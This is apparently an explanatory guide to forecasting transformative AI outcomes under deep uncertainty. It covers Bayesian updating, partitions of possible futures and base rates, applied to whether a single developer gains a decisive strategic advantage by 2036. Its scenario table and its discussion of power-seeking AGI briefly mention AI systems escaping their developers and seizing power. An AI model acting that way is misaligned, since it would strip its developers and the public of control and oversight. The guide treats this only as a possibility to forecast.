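# How to Estimate the Probability of a Transformative AI Outcome When Little Is Known

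## What the question is, and the terms needed to answer it

Estimating the probability of a transformative AI outcome means putting a number on an event that has never happened, such as machines taking over most paid work or one company's systems pulling far ahead of everyone else's, and giving reasons that others can inspect. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but these events have no past cases to count. Governments, companies and charitable funders still make plans that depend on how likely these events are. The practice draws on probability theory, forecasting research and the study of decisions under uncertainty.

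The worked example throughout is whether a single developer will come to dominate all others. A *developer* is a company or state-run project that builds the most capable AI systems. The question as worded is too vague to be given a probability, because "dominate" has several meanings, and domination may be fairly likely under one but very unlikely under another.

### Transformative AI

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

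- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

A system can pass while lacking many abilities that people have.

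Other writers use the term more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some mean change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. This is a much lower threshold, so a forecaster who uses it should give a higher probability.

Forecasts also need to specify which event they are dating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In the calculations below, transformative AI *arrives* when a system that passes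 Karnofsky's detailed test first exists, even if its effects take years to appear in the statistics.

### Credences, and how evidence changes them

A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. A credence depends on the information a person has, so two people with different information can hold different credences in the same event without either being mistaken.

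One person's credences must still fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rules for this *coherence*, given a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. No credence may be negative, and the credences must add up to 1. The credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.05 to a dominant American developer, 0.03 to a dominant Chinese one and 0.01 to a dominant developer from anywhere else (invented figures). To be coherent, the forecaster must then give 0.09 to a dominant developer and 0.91 to none.

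The best-known argument for these rules uses betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05. They would consider $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 an acceptable price for one that pays $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens. Critics reply that a person who hates gambling may refuse both tickets however confident they are. They also object that losing money is a practical failing, whereas incoherence is meant to be a fault in the beliefs themselves. Some philosophers therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, which says that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

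Coherence rules out probabilities that are inconsistent with one another, but it places almost no limit on the starting estimate. Two forecasters could assign probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 to a dominant developer emerging, and both be coherent.

When new evidence comes in, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The arithmetic is simplest with *odds*, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is then

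new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through a medical test in their MIT course notes, *Bayesian Updating*. One person in 200 has a disease. The test comes out positive for 99% of those who have it and for 2% of those who do not. Before the test, the odds that a given person has the disease are 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, so it multiplies the odds by 49.5, to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The patient is still probably healthy because the disease is so rare. Medical records can supply the starting odds and both error rates, but no records supply the starting odds or the likelihood ratio for a dominant AI developer, so a forecaster has to argue for each.

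### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists have long recognized this difficulty. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) uses "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. It uses "uncertainty" for cases too unlike others to belong to any such group. Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) similarly contrasts roulette with matters about which "we simply do not know," such as the prospect of a European war or the date at which a new invention will become obsolete.

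Knight observed that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, and that people express their opinions as probabilities either way. Keynes granted that people have to act, and so behave as though they had calculated the probabilities. Neither economist quite concluded that a probability for such an event is meaningless. The complaint was about theories built on such calculations that hide how little anyone knew. That complaint is fair, and the practical answer is to state the credence without presenting it as a measured frequency. A 10% credence that one developer will become dominant has very different backing from a 10% chance of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. A week's news could triple the credence, but news from outside the urn would not change the chance of drawing the red ball.

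*Deep uncertainty* is roughly the modern name for Knight's harder category. It means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, the right model or the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how to value the outcomes, which matters much more for choosing a policy than for estimating a probability. The question of a dominant developer involves disagreement about outcomes, model and probabilities, because forecasters differ on whether such dominance is possible at all, whether leads in AI tend to grow or shrink, and how likely dominance is.

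### Why the evidence is thin

No AI developer has ever dominated the world. Companies have dominated markets and states have dominated regions, but we would need an argument that any of those examples applies to AI.

The field that studies the question is also young. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that it had no body of resolved forecasts for checking *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, often become too easy within two years of release. Independent researchers had seldom tested the influential models of AI progress the way they would test a climate model.

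Secrecy makes the estimate harder. It would matter most to know how much AI systems already speed up the work of improving AI systems. Sarma and colleagues judge that only the leading companies are well placed to measure this, and competition gives those companies a reason to keep their measurements secret. Outsiders mostly see releases, so they can miss a company's large secret lead or mistake a late release for a sign that it has fallen behind.

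The last difficulty is specific to technologies of this kind, which can change what counts as relevant evidence. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. That lag may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will alter the balance between its developers, because software spreads over networks that already exist and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption.

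AI's short record has the same weakness. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that held top positions on benchmarks until the next one overtook it. This is good evidence that no developer had a long public lead at the time, but weaker evidence about 2034, when the field could be in a different state. People still did most of the research behind those four models, and *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, would be a different process.

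### What "dominant" can mean

A *capability lead* is a lead of at least 12 months over every rival, held for a full year. To test for one on a given date, an observer compares each rival's best system with the best system the leader had a year earlier. If any rival has caught up with that older system, the lead is shorter than 12 months. The leader has to pass this test every day for a year. To meet the definition by the end of 2036, a developer must therefore have a 12-month lead by 1 January 2036, which means that by the start of 2035 it must already have a system that no rival will match for a year. The observer would also need access to unreleased systems and an agreed set of tests, since a developer can be far ahead in programming and behind in biology.

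An *economic gap* is measured in money. For example, it could be defined as one developer earning more from AI than all its rivals combined for five years in a row, which could be checked against audited accounts. A developer with a capability lead may not have an economic one, because it may keep its best system in-house for legal or strategic reasons. A company with a slightly weaker system could earn the most if it had far more customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a route from money to power, in which AI that can stand in for human workers gives its developer a large economic advantage with no further gain in capability, and the developer then perhaps converts that advantage into stable control.

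Most people who worry about dominance have that control in mind. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and governments combined. Published definitions differ slightly. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry defines it as a position sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that it depends on the surroundings, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep the position indefinitely.

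All these definitions describe an ability, which is hard to observe. If the holder disarms its opponents, or they give in, everyone will know. Otherwise, an observer can rely only on expert judgement about what would happen in a conflict that has not taken place.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic formed without any AI developer's involvement. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by stopping others from catching up, or could choose not to. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. That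 opinion has no date and covers every kind of singleton, so it helps very little with a question about AI developers before 2037.

| Meaning | What must be true | How an observer would know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | For a full year, no rival has caught up with the system the leader had 12 months earlier | Repeated tests of every developer's best systems, including unreleased ones |
| Economic gap | One developer earns more from AI than all its rivals combined, five years running | Audited accounts |
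| Decisive strategic advantage | One developer could get its way against all rivals and governments combined | Opponents' defeat or surrender; otherwise expert judgement |
| Singleton | One agency makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world | Usually plain to see, though Bostrom allows for a machine that rules almost undetectably |

A capability lead is very different from a decisive strategic advantage, though these are the terms people most easily confuse. How much power a twelve-month lead gives depends on how fast the technology is moving. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with today's systems yet give no decisive advantage over one whose systems are only slightly behind. Rivals who expect to lose may also resort to sabotage or a military strike before the leader is ready.

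Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In a hypothetical case where an opponent can launch 1,000 warheads and the leader can stop 99% of them, ten still arrive, and few governments would accept the loss of ten cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence as well. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest take the possibility of such an advantage seriously enough to plan for it, but write that it is not at all clear one can exist.

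A decisive strategic advantage could also come without a 12-month lead. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a school of thought that holds a small lead is enough. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, progress compounds, and whoever crosses that threshold first pulls away even from a close rival. If that is right, a three-month lead might be decisive. So the probability of a 12-month lead is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the probability of a decisive strategic advantage.

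### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate of dominance covers every way the future could go, including futures in which transformative AI does not arrive in time. A conditional estimate covers only the futures in which it does. If dominance requires arrival, the two are connected by

P(dominance) = P(arrival) × P(dominance, given arrival).

Suppose, using invented figures, that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving before the end of 2036, and that, if it does, there is a 20% chance of a dominant developer by the same date. The unconditional probability of both is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Someone who mistakes the 20% for the unconditional probability overstates the chance by two thirds. The opposite mistake is to treat the 12% as conditional and multiply it by 60% again, which gives 7.2%.

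Two forecasters can also report the same probability but disagree about how likely each step is. A second forecaster might give arrival only a 15% chance but think dominance would follow 80% of the time, which also yields 12%. If transformative AI then arrives, and neither forecaster learns anything else, the first one's estimate rises to 20% and the second's to 80%.

People often repeat published figures without their conditions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study whether one artificial superintelligence or several will shape the future, and one of their worked examples gives a probability of at least 0.92 that there will be only one. The example uses illustrative inputs and assumes that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence already exists. If that assumption has a probability of 30%, which is also an illustrative number, the unconditional probability is at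 least about 28%. Their subject is also AI systems that pursue power for themselves, so even the unconditional figure doesn't apply to a question about developers. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also runs to 2036, but it covers only whether transformative AI arrives.

The simple product works only if dominance cannot happen without arrival. That is close to true for a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI, since a technology able to overpower every government at once would be transformative by almost any test. It is false for a capability lead, which could open up between ordinary systems, so the calculation for a lead needs a second term for futures without arrival. If the chance of such a lead is 35% if transformative AI arrives and 30% if it does not, the total is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 33%. The deadlines must also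 match. If the 20% in the first example referred to dominance at any later date, and only half of it fell before the end of 2036, the product would be 6%.

### The running question

The worked example will answer the question **"Will a single developer hold a decisive strategic advantage before the end of 2036?"** A yes requires that, on at least one day up to 31 December 2036, some developer could get its way against all rivals and governments combined. The developer does not have to use the advantage. The advantage also does not have to be permanent, so a yes is somewhat easier to reach than under Patell and Guest's definition. Subnuclear dominance counts as a no.

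"All governments" includes the developer's own, so a company that still had to obey American courts would not hold the advantage itself, even if its systems made the United States unbeatable. The answer would be yes if the government took over the project and ran it, because a state that runs a project counts as a developer. If the government only bought what it needed from several independent companies, the answer would be no, however great its advantage over other countries, because no single developer would hold that advantage. The answer is no for an alliance of developers for the same reason. It is also no if an AI system escapes its developer's control and seizes power for itself, since the developer then holds nothing. Many people would fear some of the outcomes that count as a no as much as a yes, but those outcomes need separate questions.

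A developer with such an advantage might have good reasons to hide it, and the answer could still be in dispute on 1 January 2037. The credence is in the fact itself, whether or not it ever becomes public.

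## List the possible futures without assuming that today's field continues

Whether one developer will hold a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on which developers exist at the time. A forecaster who considers only which of today's leading companies might pull ahead assigns zero probability to every future in which the field looks different, usually without noticing. To avoid this, the forecaster can list the separate features of the present field and treat each one as something that could change before the end of 2036.

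### The field in late 2026

Five features matter most for the running question:

- Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems and are within months of one another.
- Chinese developers are somewhat further behind. Many of their models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the trained system and run it.
- Private companies own the leading systems.
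- All the leading developers use one main technical approach. They train large neural networks on huge amounts of text, then train them further by trial and error to reason and carry out tasks.
- A few firms supply the advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gaps between developers by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap of about seven weeks. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering, so which model leads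 depends on the test. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 166 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot with Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

In June 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the three companies had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. This was broadly right, but Google was further behind at the time. On Epoch's figures, Google's best model in mid-July still scored slightly below one that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. It also scored below Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, though the error ranges overlap.

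Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which it called near parity. The two figures are compatible, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. Months are the better unit here, since the same percentage gap can mean a lot on one test and very little on another.

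Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models from any country behind the best closed models at four months in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs and six to seven months on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured four to seven months on cybersecurity in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth. A forecaster should give the lag as four to ten months, depending on the test, and remember that all these figures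 leave out systems that companies have not released.

Funding for AI is mostly private. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Computing power is concentrated in two countries. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%.

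### How often the field has changed

Ten years ago the list would have been different. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, seemed well ahead of everyone. Its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016. Google also had far more hardware than its rivals. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), its co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google's other main AI laboratory had around 100,000 graphics chips, compared with OpenAI's 600.

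Worry about Google was one reason for starting OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes that email and one from February 2016 in which Musk says DeepMind is causing "extreme mental stress". The founders feared an outcome close to a yes on the running question. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.

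Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. On 26 December that year, he wrote to its leaders that the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Retellings often omit his condition, "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", which appears in the full sentence on OpenAI's page. He went on to write that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year.

Musk's condition was sensible. Altman still believed in October 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions, according to trial documents collected by Internal Tech Emails. But OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised the billions, and by March 2023 its GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch's index. Because the condition failed, we can't tell whether Musk's forecast was right. It was still a poor guide to what would happen, since it left out the chance that the funding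 would change. Suppose that chance was 30% and that, with the money, OpenAI had a 50% chance of becoming relevant (both figures are invented). The unconditional probability would then have been 15%, even if Musk was right that OpenAI had no chance without the money.

Evidence also cannot raise a credence of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds and zero times anything is zero. Someone who really held that credence could not have changed their mind about OpenAI, whatever it went on to build.

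The email is famous because its forecast turned out so badly, and OpenAI published it to help win a lawsuit. It shows that a well-informed insider can badly misjudge a field, but not how often this happens. Epoch's list of top-scoring models is better evidence, because nobody picked the cases for their drama. Between March 2023 and June 2026, the company with the highest score changed nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The differences in score were often smaller than the measurement error. OpenAI held the top score for about 86% of those days, so most of the changes were short interruptions of its lead. The longest unbroken lead was GPT-4's, at just over 11 months.

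Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 it had caught up with OpenAI. A forecaster who listed every AI laboratory in the world in 2016 would therefore have missed one of the leaders of 2026.

The technical approach changed as well. In January 2018 Brockman described OpenAI's "credible path" to advanced AI as self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with one another in simulated worlds. Language was a smaller project. In December 2018 Altman hoped that within a year OpenAI's systems could write short stories and hold a good conversation. Language models then became the centre of the field. The approach changed again in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Scores on Epoch's index had been rising by 6 points a year for models without this training and 14 for models with it.

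Other features lasted. Google was near the front in 2016 and still is. Private companies also led then, although Brockman's July 2017 plan had OpenAI moving from a non-profit to a for-profit and then to a "Government project (when: ??)". Neural networks were the main method throughout, and Nvidia supplied most of the chips for them. Of the five features of late 2026, private ownership and concentrated chip supply were already present a decade ago. The close three-way race and the strong Chinese developers came later. Whether the technical approach is new depends on how broadly one describes it.

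### Suppose each feature false

The list of features gives a method for finding futures that would not otherwise come to mind:

1. Write each feature as a statement that could be false on a given date.
2. Suppose it is false in, say, 2032, and ask what could have happened. Leave aside for now whether that is likely.
3. Ask who then builds the most capable systems, and whether one developer could hold a decisive strategic advantage.
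4. Combine futures that are really the same, and separate those that overlap.
5. Give probabilities only when the list is finished, since people tend to stop looking once the numbers add up.

The three American leaders may not stay within months of each other. One may pull away from the rest. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this if AI research is automated, because a few months' lead would then mean far more progress. Two of them may merge, or a company that now trails may pass all three. If Chinese developers catch up, one of them could take the lead.

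If private ownership has ended, a government has probably taken over a leading company or started its own project. This would be a return to an older pattern, since public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, as Segal points out. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

If the technical approach has changed and the new one needs few chips, a small newcomer could overtake companies that have spent hundreds of billions on data centres. If it needs even more chips than the current approach, the present leaders would have the advantage. A war over Taiwan could suddenly end today's chip supply, leaving each developer with only the chips it already had.

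A sixth feature is easy to miss because it has always been true: developers are free to build more capable systems whenever they can. If that changed, the result would be a halt. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that by late November 2026 even OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on how far capabilities should go, with safeguards in place before each step up. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040 and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in the meantime. It presents this future as a recommendation, so it shows that a long halt is conceivable, but not that one is likely.

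These futures overlap. For instance, a government could take over a merged company, or a newcomer could be a state project. A *partition* is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must come true, so making one requires removing the overlaps. The simplest way is to choose one day and ask a series of questions about it in order, stopping at the first yes. Here, that day is the first on which a developer holds a decisive strategic advantage, or 31 December 2036 if none does by then.

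| Future | Question, asked in this order | Could the running question be a yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Have AI systems escaped their developers and taken power? | No |
| Halt | Has an agreement, a law or a war stopped all work on more capable systems? | Almost certainly not |
| State-run project | Does a government run the leading project? | Yes |
| Merger | Do two or more of today's three leaders lead as one body? | Yes for a single company; no if it answers to several governments |
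| Newcomer with a new method | Does a developer outside today's three lead, using a different approach? | Yes, if rivals cannot copy the method in time |
| Newcomer with today's method | Does a developer outside today's three lead, using today's approach? | Yes |
| Breakaway | Is one of today's three ahead of every rival by 12 months or more? | Yes, if the lead is large enough |
| Continuation | Does one of today's three lead by less than 12 months? | Only if a small lead is enough |
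| Catch-all | None of the above | Unknown |

Only the continuation row resembles the present. A forecaster can ask the questions in any convenient order, but will count some futures twice if they change the order halfway.

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. In the first, an international body enforces safety standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The second, which Altman called the "Demis plan", would merge the main laboratories or pool their work in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. That institution would supply models to participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, the first company whose AI can improve itself uses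 its new economic power to take computing away from everyone else and "melt" their chips. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying of the third, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He prefers the first. A Chinese article, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that OpenAI expects to decide within a year which plan to promote.

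The Demis plan belongs in the merger row. The Eliezer plan is a breakaway, and of the three it comes nearest to a yes on the running question. The inspection plan could end in a halt, or it could leave several companies competing under common rules, which is continuation. A forecaster who took Altman's three proposals as a complete list would miss a national project, a newcomer and ordinary unregulated competition. Altman was describing proposals people had made, so his list leaves out outcomes that nobody wants or plans. The first two proposals also need companies or governments to cooperate on a large scale, but Altman told the same staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

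### The arithmetic of persistence

A feature of today's field can be very likely to last another year but doubtful over ten. If it has a 95% chance of lasting each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If five such features change independently of one another, the chance that all of them last ten years is 0.60^5, or about 8%. The 95% is an invented figure, but most people would call a feature with those odds stable.

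| Years from now | One feature still holds | All five still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |

The result depends heavily on the annual figure. If each feature has a 99% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all five last ten years is about 60%, but this falls to about 0.5% if the annual chance is 90%. The record is roughly consistent with 95%, since two or three of the five features had already held for a decade. But we can't establish a rate from a handful of features picked because they are true today.

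Independence is also a strong assumption. A war over Taiwan might change the chip supply, the ownership of the companies and their ranking at once. When changes happen together, they are concentrated in fewer futures, so more futures have no changes. In the extreme case, where all five features either last or end together, the chance that they all last is the same as for one of them, 60%. If each feature has a 95% chance of lasting each year, the chance that all five last is probably between 8% and 60%.

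An 8% chance that the field keeps all five features means a 92% chance that at least one changes. That doesn't make dominance more likely, because many changes, such as a halt or a crowd of new competitors, make a dominant developer less likely. It also doesn't make any particular alternative likely. A forecaster who concludes from "today's field probably won't last" that there will probably be a government project hasn't compared that project with everything else that could happen.

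The opposite error is to ignore the present field, for example by concluding from the story of DeepMind and OpenAI that anyone could lead in 2027. The table gives a 77% chance that all five features will still hold in a year, and the record supports a good deal of confidence over such a short time. Since 2023, every model with the top score on Epoch's index has come from one of the same three American companies. The present field is the best evidence available for a question about 2027, but much weaker evidence for one about 2036.

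The last row of the table understates how much the present matters, because the running question covers every day up to the end of 2036. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a decisive advantage, if it comes, is equally likely to come in each of the next ten years. Averaged over those years, the chance that a single feature still holds when the advantage comes is 76%, and the chance that all five do is 32%, compared with 8% at the end of the period. A forecaster who expects AI to take over AI research within two or three years should therefore study today's companies closely, while one who expects it in the mid-2030s has much less reason to.

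### What the list leaves out

The last row of the partition is the *catch-all*, which stands for everything nobody has thought of. People tend to give it too little.

In a classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh branch for all other problems. People who saw it gave the last branch 7.8% on average. A second group saw the same diagram without the starting system, ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it 14%. A third group saw the diagram without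 the battery, fuel system and other engine trouble. They should have given the last branch 61.1%, but gave it 22.7%.

Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. In the second group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Hirt and Castellan (1988) later argued that some of the shift occurs because a person who sees no branch for the ignition may reasonably count some ignition faults as battery faults. Even so, a forecaster who leaves a state-run project off the list is likely to spread its probability over the remaining companies, and so overestimate the chances of each.

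The mechanics could at least have named the missing causes, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about possibilities that nobody has yet conceived. Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues that in many past cases it was not. Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material, though the evidence of his day fitted that idea about as well. Critics reply that modern science has many more people looking for alternatives, so it should do better. This reply is harder to make for AI forecasting, where a fairly small number of writers read one another and often start from the same few scenarios.

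In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) study how a rational person should reason when some possibilities are missing from their list. They call this *unawareness*, and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty about which possibility on the list is true. People can suspect that they are unaware without knowing what they are missing, and they can record that suspicion by adding a catch-all to the list.

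The catch-all, "something nobody has thought of", has no proper likelihood ratio. Nobody can say how probable this year's chip sales would be if it were going to happen, since that depends on what the something is. Its probability therefore has to be based on other grounds.

The best of these is a record of past surprises. A forecaster can collect lists of possible futures that people wrote about ten years before the outcome, in AI and in fields that change at a similar speed, and count how many omitted what happened. If 6 of 40 lists omitted the outcome (invented figures), 15% is a defensible starting estimate of the chance that a new list will omit it. The count needs a clear rule for what was "on the list", because in hindsight almost any outcome can seem to fit a vague item such as "new competitors emerge".

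Another test is how often people still suggest new futures. Suppose 20 people each suggest five futures, and 12 of the 100 suggestions are futures that nobody else named. Good–Turing estimation, a method used in ecology, puts the chance that the next suggestion will be new at about 12 in 100. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep looking, but it does not give the probability of the catch-all. The next new idea may be very unlikely to happen, and people who all read the same things will run out of ideas while many possibilities are still missing from the list.

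Other common arguments don't justify the probability given to the catch-all. Having thought hard for a long time is no evidence that the list is complete. Nor is being unable to think of anything else, because someone who had missed a possibility would be in the same position. Giving the catch-all an equal share with every other row makes its probability depend on how finely the author divided the list. Giving it the few per cent left over from the other items doesn't estimate the chance that the list has missed something.

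Careful wording can't remove the problem either. The category "a developer outside today's three" includes companies that nobody has imagined, so the partition already covers some unforeseen futures. But a forecaster who sets the category's probability by thinking of xAI, Meta and Moonshot will set it too low, for the same reason that people gave too little probability to "all other problems".

The catch-all for unforeseen futures also limits how precise the final answer can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the listed futures contribute 4 percentage points to the probability of a dominant developer, and that the catch-all has a probability of 10%. The answer could then be anywhere from 4%, if no unforeseen future would produce a dominant developer, to 14%, if all of them would. A forecaster has to choose a figure in that range with little to go on except the share of listed futures that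 would produce one.

### When a new possibility appears

Someone will eventually think of a future that isn't on the list. How to handle it depends on whether an existing row already covers it. For example, a chip manufacturer might stop selling its best chips and use them to build the leading AI system. The row for a newcomer with today's method already covers this. If that row had 8%, the forecaster can split it into 2% for chip manufacturers and 6% for all other newcomers. But if the suggestion shows that 8% was too low because the forecaster had only considered AI companies, the forecaster should raise the row's total and lower the other rows so that the probabilities still add up to 100%.

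A suggested future may fit no existing row. For example, millions of people might pool their home computers to train the most capable system, so that no company or government builds it. If the catch-all was at 10% and the new future seems 3% likely, the simplest course is to give it its own row, lower the catch-all to 7%, and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

That is right only if the forecaster had expected to be missing about this much. A serious possibility that everyone overlooked may be a sign that there are more. In that case, the catch-all should stay at 10%, and the 3% has to come from the named rows, reducing their total from 90% to 87%. The usual rule is to multiply each of these rows by 87/90, so a row with 30% falls to 29%. Karni and Vierø (2013) defend a rule of this kind, which they call "reverse Bayesianism", on which learning of a new possibility should not change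 the ratios between the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson reject proportional shrinking as a general rule, because a new possibility can bear on some of the old ones more than others. The home computer example supports them. If people could train leading systems at home, governments would find a halt much harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a giant data centre but can't search ten million homes. The probability of a halt should then fall by more than its proportional share, while the probability of a breakaway by one of today's leaders might fall by less. Shrinking every row by the same proportion is a reasonable default, but a forecaster who has an argument like this one should reassess how likely each row is now that the new future is on the list.

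## Choose a starting probability when nothing like it has happened

Bayes' rule uses evidence to update odds, so a forecaster needs a starting probability. There is no past frequency to use because no developer has ever held a decisive strategic advantage. Several methods produce a starting probability from almost no information, but their answers to the running question range from 1% to 91%, depending on choices that are easy to make without noticing.

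### Equal shares

The simplest method is the *principle of indifference*, also called the principle of insufficient reason. If there are K possibilities and no evidence favours any of them, each gets a probability of 1/K. This works for a die because we already know a good deal about it, namely that its faces are alike in every way that affects how it lands.

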